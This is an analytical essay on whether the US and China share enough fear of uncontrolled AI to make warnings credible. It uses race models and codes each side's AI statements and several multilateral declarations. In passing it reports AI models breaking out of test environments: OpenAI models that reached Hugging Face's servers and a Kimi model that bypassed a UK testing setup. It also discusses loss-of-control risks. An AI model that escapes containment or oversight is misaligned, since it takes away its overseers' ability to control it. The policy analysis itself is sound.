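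How much fear the two countries share also depends on whose control Chinese officials have in mind. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on September 13 listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that Chen put social stability first and cyber threats second, and didn't mention human extinction. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) treats preserving the Party's control as inseparable from China's pursuit of AI.

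A government may call for keeping AI under human control because it fears deepfakes and online dissent, or because it fears an AI system copying itself across the world's servers. Only the second fear gives it a particular stake in whether American engineers can control American systems, so only that fear counts toward w.

Fear of uncontrolled AI and national rivalry can appear in the same text, as in one Chinese response to an incident in July 2026. During a security test, two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), writing on Qiushi's website, reported a growing view that loss of control was a real risk, but blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety and firmly rejected giving up AI development. Chinese systems have similar problems. In August, Moonshot's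 Kimi K3 model bypassed a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Some Chinese companies also seem keen on self-improving AI, which alarms Qing Yuan. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Companies don't speak for the Party, but Beijing has considerable power over them, and a government that thought human survival was at stake would probably want to use that power.

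### American evidence of fear

The clearest American sacrifices have come from companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Slowing down in a fast market is expensive, so these steps are some evidence that the companies are really concerned, but they aren't much evidence that the government is. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

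The US government's main contribution that month was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the accord as committing the six companies to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. The American and Chinese governments therefore both want companies to keep their systems under control, but neither government's measures require them to slow down.

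A frightened government might still refuse to slow down alone if its rival would carry on, so that isn't proof that either government's fear is weak. Gan models competing labs and finds that when one lab holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, so the danger falls much less than under a rule that binds them all. If the same is true of states, the better test of a government's fear is whether it would accept limits that also bound its rival.

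### Evidence of rivalry

On the day Qing Yuan's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department announced a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to data centers abroad, which Chinese companies can use to get around existing controls. The rule also requires new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Its stated purpose, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

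In the formula, b is the restraint Washington would want from Beijing if there were no danger at all. The chip rule gives a rough idea of its size. The rule's stated purpose depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese lab with excellent safety tests would face the same restriction as a careless one. Washington therefore seems to want a lot of Chinese restraint whatever the danger, which suggests a bias b well above 1/4 on the training of advanced models.

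Officials may have had other reasons for the rule. Johnson links it to growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons. Terrorists' use of AI for either would threaten both countries. But if the worry is that the Chinese state would use advanced AI against the United States, it belongs in g, because Washington would want China to slow down even if China could fully control the AI. Officials may also have been closing an embarrassing gap, since the rule followed reports about $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China.

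Donald Trump made the simplest case for a large g in September 2026, when reporters in Ireland asked him about the dangers of AI and he replied, "Whoever wins with AI wins." This too is a costless statement, and he may have wanted to reassure investors or worry Beijing. It is more believable than a statement of fear only because his government's conduct on chips is consistent with it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes forceful joint action very difficult.

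Beijing responds much as the model predicts for a receiver who suspects a large g. In another column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials dismissed some of September's American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing could have discounted the warnings simply because they came from companies that compete with Chinese ones, even if it shared much of the fear.

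### Why a shared disaster may not stop a race

Models of AI races make different assumptions about the losses from a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known model in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed, the winner's level of safety determines the chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster reduces every competitor's payoff to zero. The competitors still give up some safety, because each improves its chance of winning by doing so and expects the others to do the same.

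How far the two countries' interests align depends on how bad it is to lose to a rival. Suppose Washington can develop AI carefully, with a 50 percent chance of winning the race and no risk of disaster. If it cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 80 percent, but a win then carries a one-in-five risk of disaster. Beijing is careful either way. For Washington, a safe American win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a safe Chinese win 1 − e, where e is the degree of hostility. Washington averages 1 − 0.5e by being careful and 0.84 − 0.2e by cutting corners, so it prefers to cut corners once e is above about 0.53. It then accepts a 16 percent chance of a disaster that would hurt it as much as anyone.

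*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. A partial precedent is President Eisenhower's decision to authorize American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war nobody intended, but he gave up some of his own control over the weapons for a better chance of stopping an invasion.

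The Eisenhower case comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), which models two states racing to use a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker but safer version, or use the most powerful version it can build. A state that is behind usually waits if hostility is moderate or if it has little chance of catching up. If hostility is high and it is close behind, it cuts corners on safety. In the model, greater hostility either makes a disaster more likely or has no effect. Chip controls that kept China only slightly behind could therefore increase the danger that both sides say they fear.

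*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds uncertainty about the rival's capabilities. The disaster it models also affects every state. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. Knowing each other's capabilities lowers the overall risk except when a small lead is likely to decide the race. This complicates backing up warnings with test results, because the results also reveal to the rival how close the race is.

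Other models make the losses private. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, so its rivals have no direct stake in its safety. Under that assumption, Washington would have little reason to warn Beijing. A software failure that ruined one Chinese company would resemble this case, while an AI system that escaped onto the internet would resemble Armstrong's model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also used private risks, and found that players who were behind made less safe choices. So people who are behind may take more risks even if they alone would bear the losses.

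Gan tries to separate two forces that make labs go too fast: each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each wants the commercial prize. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Removing the prize before the other force closes more than nine-tenths of the gap between racing and the common rule. The prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 percent.

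These figures depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed the speed of the race and the chance of catastrophe, then chose how much labs want to win so that they would race that fast despite the danger. A lab might also race because it thinks the danger is small. The same problem affects any attempt to infer a government's motives from its conduct. Fast development by China or the United States could mean a strong desire to win or a low estimate of the risk, and an accident could quickly change that estimate.

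### Fear of the winner

The United States and China may also fear AI that works as intended. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" to describe how a state with an overwhelming lead in AI might threaten another country's survival. They doubt that such a lead is technically possible but think governments could fear it enough to consider a preventive attack or to develop AI more recklessly themselves.

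Fear that the other country will win isn't a shared interest, even if both governments feel it equally strongly, because it makes each want the other to slow down. In the formula, this fear raises g, since a slower rival is less likely to win whatever the level of danger. A poll showing that officials in both capitals were terrified of advanced AI would therefore be little evidence about b unless it distinguished fear of the AI from fear of the people who would own it.

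Promises do little to calm this fear, because of the commitment problem Fearon described. Patell and Guest add that a state's intentions could change, because new leaders take office and great power may alter what existing leaders want. The fact that private companies do most of the AI work in America would not necessarily help either. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat leading players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers regularly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

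Some Chinese developers have the same worry about American companies. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also said he was staying in the race because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. His post went viral, which suggests that the feeling isn't rare, though it doesn't show what officials think.

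The two fears partly offset each other, because winning is worth less if the winner can't control what it has built. If θ is also the chance that the winner loses control, Washington's competitive gain shrinks from g·y to g(1 − θ)·y. The bias becomes (1 − θ)g/(2w), which falls to zero as loss of control becomes certain. With g at 0.3 and w at 1, Washington still has only two messages, but the cutoff between them moves from 0.20 to 0.29, and the share of variance removed rises from 48 to 61 percent. The limit is still g below half of w, because Washington is as biased as before when it finds no danger.

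### How large the overlap might be

On the hopeful reading, both governments have begun to treat loss of control as a practical problem, and they agree more than their rivalry suggests. China's frameworks have developed steadily since 2024, a leading Party journal has now raised the possibility of human extinction, and neither government can be sure of containing an escaped system built by the other. Each could still reasonably keep racing, since stopping alone achieves little. On this reading, a few more incidents like the one at Hugging Face could raise w faster than g.

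On the less hopeful reading, both governments fear uncontrolled AI but care much more about their rivalry. This reading better fits their conduct on how fast to build frontier systems. Neither the Chinese rules nor the White House accord limits the speed of development, Washington restricts chips regardless of how safe the models are, and Beijing rejects calls to slow down as a trick. On this question b is probably above 1/4, so a general warning would convey almost no information.

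The two countries' interests probably overlap much more when neither would lose ground by responding usefully. If Washington told Beijing that a model had escaped by exploiting a particular flaw, China could fix the flaw without slowing its research. Washington would therefore have little to gain by inventing the story, and Beijing could reasonably take the warning seriously, though Washington might hesitate to reveal the flaw for security reasons.

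The balance between fear and rivalry can change. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a deal in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side would then gain less from the other's failure. When the rewards for leading are high, though, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. The chip rule of November 16 moves the United States and China away from such a deal.

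Better data could narrow the estimate of b. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen experts on whether the two countries see AI alike. Such interviews can show what people worry about, but a dozen are too few to show how common each view is among officials. An anonymous survey could ask American and Chinese officials how much, on a scale from 0 to 1, they would want the other country to slow down if AI posed no risk of escaping control. Their answers would estimate b directly. The survey should also ask how likely they think a loss of control is, because differing risk estimates can create a bias even between governments with the same goals.

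Officials might answer strategically if they thought the other government would read the results, so researchers would still need to check the answers against what each government does. They could compare how much each government spends on keeping AI under control with how much it spends on making AI more capable. They could also look at whether the United States ever offered chips to Chinese labs that accepted outside safety inspections, and whether China let the inspectors in.

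## What the United States and China said about AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024, but the passages they published afterwards rarely run to more than a few sentences. Short statements can still inform a rival if they rule out plans that the speaker might otherwise have had. How much a statement rules out depends on four elements:

- who is bound, meaning which government, agency or company has to act or hold back
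- what act the statement covers
- what threshold applies, meaning how large, serious or advanced something must be before it counts
- by when the speaker has to comply

An element is clear if two outsiders who knew the facts would agree on whether a given case met it. It is partial if the speaker mentioned it but the outsiders could reasonably disagree, and missing if they would have no basis for judging. A missing date matters less for a standing promise, such as never letting software launch a missile, than for a promise to set something up.

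The two governments can specify who will do what, how much and by when. After the Washington summit in September 2026, the White House reported that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). That commitment includes a buyer, an act, an amount and a deadline, although it isn't clear whether the amount is for each year or for both together.

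### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them in California. The delegations issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its officials had taken a stern position on American restrictions against Chinese AI. Neither complaint was new, and neither side promised anything.

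On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence, along with a more general one about developing military AI prudently. The nuclear sentence is more precise about which decision it covers than any of the later statements. It also applies to every use of a nuclear weapon, so nobody can argue that a particular use is too small to count.

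The two leaders affirmed a need for human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it, and Biden had only nine weeks left in office. They also didn't define control. A president would arguably still be in control with five minutes to accept or reject a strike that software had recommended, or when relying on an automated warning that nobody had time to question.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

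Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the two meetings, along with tariff cuts and a longer trade truce.

Just before the September summit, the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). On September 24, Trump said that super intelligence would be a big topic with Xi, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

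The White House published its account of the results on September 25, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list. The AI passages in the two accounts match almost line for line.

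| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
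| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The first difference hardly matters. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they were presumably counting the September talks as the first.

The dates are a little further apart. An October meeting would have fit the American timing but not the Chinese. A meeting on November 20 would have fit the Chinese timing, but the American only if "by November" means by the end of the month.

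The difference in terms could matter more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) report that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Yet the State Council used "AI" throughout, and Beijing's Foreign Ministry did not adopt the new term. It said only that it respected Trump's choice and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

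The Trump administration uses "SI" (superintelligence) for AI in general, so the two governments probably meant the same thing. But many engineers use "superintelligence" only for systems that surpass people, so a government that didn't want to report an accident with an ordinary model could say that the American version doesn't cover it.

The episode is also a reason to be careful with accounts from only one side. The White House announced that Xi had accepted a new word, but the Chinese government didn't use it the next day.

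### The incident channel

The new channel is defined in less detail than the nuclear hotline, to which some headlines compared it. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in June 1963, they specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teleprinters at each end. In 1971 they also made a commitment that has all four elements. Each agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

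The September 2026 texts make clear only that both governments are to establish the channel for reporting incidents. The governments didn't define an incident, which could be a model that escapes from its developer, a cyberattack by criminals using AI, a drone that crosses a border or a chatbot that helps someone make a poison. They also didn't name the offices at each end, set a deadline for a report, or say whether the receiver has to reply.

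They also did not say whether a government must report an accident at a private company. If the channel had existed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the September wording would have allowed Washington either to report the escape, because the models might have spread, or to keep quiet, because the incident involved two companies and no Chinese system.

Military accidents are another gap. In the Chinese list, the AI item is separate from the two armed forces' agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, and neither item mentions the other. If one side's autonomous aircraft strayed into the other's airspace, officials would first have to settle which arrangement applied.

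A more exact version could be short. Each government could promise to notify a named office within 24 hours of learning that a model developed on its territory had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. Hard cases would remain, and the arrangement would depend on companies telling their own governments promptly. But a rival could sometimes establish that the other side had broken the promise, which is nearly impossible with the September wording.

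### November 2026

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the most detailed American account of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech in New York on November 10, he said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He described the channel as a way to alert each other to "serious" incidents, a qualification that neither government's September text included. He also warned that the two countries' interests wouldn't always coincide.

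Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement to establish guardrails. The summary in Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that Trump said the two leaders had agreed that having guardrails was good. They could agree on that without either of them committing to establish any.

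On the same day, Trump also said that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress SI and wouldn't allow it, according to BigGo Finance. His words apply equally well to international and American rules.

In a CNBC interview the day after the meeting, Bessent stated his claim about military AI in three ways that set different limits: humans should be involved in "any" military decision that SI makes, SI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major military operation "should be launched" without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The last covers only the start of a large operation and allows software to run everything afterwards. "Involved" is a weaker word than the "control" of 2024, because someone who watches a screen is involved.

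No Chinese text has confirmed any of the three versions. Xi's call for human control of AI, as Xinhua reported it, was a proposal by one leader and didn't mention armed forces.

Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration on the same day that, according to Reuters, dealt with nuclear risks, United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) goes through the text phrase by phrase. The nuclear passages it quotes contain the old sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won and a promise of dialogue with no date, venue or agenda. They don't repeat the 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear use, although it would have fitted there.

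### The statements coded

| Statement | Who is bound | Act covered | Threshold | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Nuclear use, Lima, November 2024 | Partial: leaders affirmed a need | Partial: nuclear decisions, but "control" is undefined | Clear: every use | Missing |
| Better communication on AI risks, May and September 2026 | Clear: both governments | Partial: no method given | Missing | Missing |
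| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Clear: both governments | Partial: exchange views | Missing | Clear in the Chinese text, partial in the American |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Clear: both governments | Partial: set it up, with no duty to use it | Missing | Missing |
| Bessent's speech, November 10, 2026 | Partial: he "expects" an exchange | Partial: share testing practices | Partial: "advanced" models, "serious" incidents | Missing |
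| Trump on guardrails, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Partial: both think them good | Missing | Missing: "minimum" is undefined | Missing |
| Xi on human control, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Partial: both countries "should" | Partial: "control" is undefined | Clear: all AI | Missing |
| Bessent on military AI, November 20, 2026 | Partial: only Washington says both agreed | Partial: "involved" is undefined | Partial: "any" or "major" | Missing |

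The agreements to talk are the only statements in which it is clear who is bound, and the only date in the table is for a meeting. Wherever the two governments came closer to promising restraint, at least one of them could deny having promised it.

A clear threshold doesn't help much by itself. Xi's statement has one because it covers all AI, but he didn't say what control would require, so the two outsiders would still disagree about whether a particular system was under control.

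Other people would code some of these cells differently. They could argue, for example, that affirming a need in a published text binds both states well enough, or that setting up a channel is a clear act. Neither change would affect the gap between promises to talk and promises of restraint.

### What a rival could have learned

We can judge how informative each statement was by asking which plans or beliefs a speaker would have had to abandon, hide or explain away to make it.

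In the Geneva readouts, the United States complained about Chinese misuse of AI and China complained about American restrictions. Each would have done so whatever it privately thought about the danger of AI, so the readouts gave neither government much reason to change its mind about how the other saw that danger.

The Lima sentence would have been awkward for a government planning to let software order a nuclear launch. Washington learned more from it than Beijing, which learned little because the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop. In May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledges, and the Lima sentence was the first time China did so jointly with the United States.

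Even so, Washington can't have learned very much from Beijing's agreement. The narrow overlap of interests that makes a promise about nuclear launches believable also makes it unsurprising, because Beijing was never likely to want AI in control of its missiles. Suppose Washington was already 90 percent sure that China had no such plan, and that a China with such a plan would have agreed to the statement half the time. China's agreement would then raise Washington's confidence to about 95 percent.

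*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* points out that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, yet he agreed to the September dialogue. The dialogue covers "risks and benefits", so a government interested only in the benefits could attend without embarrassment. Beijing could conclude that Washington was willing to talk, but it shouldn't have become much more confident that Washington was worried about the risks.

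Bessent's speech is slightly more informative. It would have been awkward for an administration that meant to keep all its testing methods secret or let companies release advanced models untested. But he used the word "expect", which is easy to take back, and he runs the Treasury, which doesn't test AI models. Chinese officials also had to judge whether he spoke for the whole government. He had disagreed with the Commerce Secretary over AI chips, although according to AsiaOne, he told CNBC after Shenzhen that everyone in the administration was committed to following Trump's instructions.

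Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding would be awkward for a government that planned to let software start a major war on its own. Few governments probably want that, since leaders like to make such decisions themselves. Armed forces are more likely to want software that intercepts missiles, picks targets for drones or responds to a cyberattack within seconds. The narrower versions of Bessent's statement allow all of this. They also allow an officer to approve 1,000 targets in a day, which would leave less than 90 seconds for each one even if the officer worked all 24 hours.

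Leaving "major" undefined has much the same effect as poor surveillance. If Washington could pass off half of its breaches as minor operations, a year without an obvious breach would reassure Beijing no more than if Beijing had failed to detect half of them.

China's failure to confirm Bessent's account may be more informative than the account itself. In 2024 both governments published the same sentence on nuclear use, so Chinese officials don't object in principle to publishing such statements. They could easily have published another if they were content for others to hold them to it. Perhaps they regarded the exchange as a conversation rather than an agreement, or perhaps they want more freedom to automate than Bessent implied. They may also have disliked an American announcing Xi's views on television. Washington should be a little less confident of the understanding than if Beijing had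 repeated it.

Trump's refusals are probably the most informative American statements in this record. A president who wanted China to hold back and planned to accept strong limits himself would have had good reason to say so. Trump instead announced that he wanted to leave SI where it was, giving up any restraint that Beijing might have shown if he had sounded willing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing saw an even chance that Washington would accept strong limits within a year. If a president who intended to accept them would talk like this one time in ten, and a president who didn't would do so six times in ten, the chance falls to about 14 percent. But Trump may have been speaking to American companies and investors, whom a president might want to reassure whatever he was planning, and then Beijing would learn less from the remark. His approval of "minimum guardrails" does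 little to offset the remark, since almost any policy is compatible with an undefined minimum.

Xi's call for human control would conflict with very few plans for AI, because hardly any government would admit to wanting AI outside its control. An American analyst who wanted to know whether Chinese leaders feared runaway systems or threats to the Party would learn more from the Qiushi essay, despite its faults as evidence.

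### Opening a channel and using it

An agreement to set up a channel conveys no information about accidents. A government that intended to hide all its own accidents could still agree, since it would have no duty to report them and might learn something from the other side. At most, the agreement is weak evidence that both governments think they might one day want to talk about an AI incident.

The value of a channel for reporting accidents depends on how often each side would use it. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance of a serious American accident in any given month. If Washington would report half of its accidents, a month without a report lowers Beijing's estimate to about 18 percent. If Washington would report nine in ten, the estimate falls to about 4 percent. If Washington would never report one, the estimate stays at 30 percent, just as it would without a channel.

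Beijing has no record it can use to judge which of these cases applies. Experience with other channels isn't encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs. China declined, although the telephone link had existed for about fifteen years.

A report's credibility also depends on its content. Admitting that one's own model has escaped is embarrassing and may show a rival where one's security is weak, so the rival has some reason to believe the admission. Complaining that the other side's model has caused trouble is much easier, and any rival might do it. Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. If American officials used the channel mostly to repeat that complaint, the Chinese would soon discount whatever came through it, including a real warning.

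Outsiders can check whether the dialogue meets, an advantage it has over the channel. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor AsiaOne's report of his later interview mentions a session of it. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Since the September texts don't specify who has to attend, either government could call that discussion the promised exchange.

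As of December 5, Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may well dominate the meeting, because the tariff cuts aren't final and the truce runs out on January 10. If the two leaders discuss AI again, outsiders would learn more from the names of the offices at each end of the incident channel than from another agreement that humans should stay in control.

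## Multilateral AI declarations

In February 2026, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States endorsed the same declaration on AI after a summit in New Delhi. By the end of that month, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran, and American forces were using the AI system Maven to help identify targets, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The declaration doesn't mention war, so these actions didn't violate it.

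A year earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a declaration in Paris that required hardly more. If signing has no consequences and commits nobody to anything, no government should mind doing it. Observers may therefore learn more from a refusal than from a signature.

### Who signed

Most of the texts come from two summit series. One started at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and deals mainly with civilian AI. The other, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started in The Hague the same year. The United States also drafted a political declaration on military AI and asked others to endorse it. The totals below include international organizations.

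| Text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 29, later 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 28 | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 91 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, November 2023 | 47 | Yes | No |
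| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Some of these totals grew after the summits. The New Delhi figure comes from CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, while AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 names. At the A Coruña summit, 35 countries endorsed the Pathways to Action, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45.

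Accounts differ on whether China supported the first military text in 2023. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* both list China among the supporters, but Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that China stayed out in both 2023 and 2024. China probably did support the 2023 text, since two separate accounts agree that it did.

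### What they promised

This table takes the most specific commitment in each text and scores it on the same four elements as the American and Chinese statements.

| Text | Most specific commitment | Who is bound | Act | Threshold | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Support a research network on frontier AI safety | Clear | Partial: "support" | Partial: "frontier" AI | Missing |
| Seoul | Identify when a model's risks become unacceptable without safeguards | Clear | Partial: work on it together | Partial: promised, not set | Missing: no deadline reported |
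| Paris | Start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel | Clear | Partial: "initiate" | Missing | Missing |
| New Delhi | Continue cooperating | Partial: they "look forward" to it | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Call to Action | Use military AI lawfully and without undermining international security | Clear | Partial: "undermine" is undefined | Clear: all military AI | Missing |
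| Political declaration | Let a state's own defense staff audit how it develops military AI | Clear | Clear | Clear: all military AI | Missing |
| Blueprint | Keep human control of all actions concerning nuclear use | Partial: "essential", but nobody promises it | Partial: "control" is undefined | Clear: all such actions | Missing |
| Pathways | Give operators a structured training phase | Partial: an invitation | Partial: no length or content | Clear: all military AI | Clear: before operational use |

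The civilian texts mention danger much less over time. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of unintended problems in controlling AI (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The word "risk" appears 18 times in that declaration, alone or in a compound, but only once in the Paris statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) and never in the New Delhi declaration. The Bletchley signatories called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of "potential risks", while those in New Delhi called it only important to better understand "potential security aspects". The New Delhi text also uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

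The Seoul ministers came closest to a limit on frontier AI when they agreed to work out shared thresholds for unacceptable risk, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports. If they had set those thresholds, an outsider could have checked whether a model crossed one. But neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text contains a threshold.

The US-led political declaration is more precise about what each state should do. American officials wanted to describe irresponsible behavior "in far more granular detail" than the Call to Action did, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the audit measure, one of ten, concerns a state's own defense personnel and gives outsiders no access.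 A rival would therefore know what the promise meant but struggle to tell whether anyone was keeping it.

Some of the promises also became weaker during the negotiations. The February 2023 version, listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and for systems that people could disengage or switch off. The November version dropped the first phrase and mentioned switching a system off only as an example of a safeguard. The negotiators removed a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. Lawfare attributes this to signatories who felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimize them. China wasn't among the endorsers, so a declaration can lose its most important restraint even when a rival hasn't signed it.

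The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes the United States and China, also took up AI in 2026. In July, its ministers adopted a statement that set out a framework for regional cooperation. On November 17, just before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting announced an important consensus on AI but gave no details, according to *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026). The announcement contains none of the four elements, except that it implies the members agreed on something.

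### Why Britain and the United States refused at Paris

On the day, Downing Street said that the Paris text didn't reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and denied that the decision was about the United States (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*). It also complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and paid too little attention to hard questions of national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated both complaints in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to identify anything in the statement that the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

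Britain's later conduct makes its explanation harder to accept. It endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains nothing on global governance or national security. One obvious difference is that the United States signed this time. But Britain doesn't always follow Washington, since it endorsed the Pathways to Action, which the United States refused. Perhaps Britain was unusually anxious not to annoy a new American administration in February 2025. Alternatively, it may have meant what it said then and lowered its standards a year later.

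The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that the United States objected to wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI". At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that using cheap technology from authoritarian states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. The declaration's signatories, who included China, also backed a new global dialogue on AI governance.

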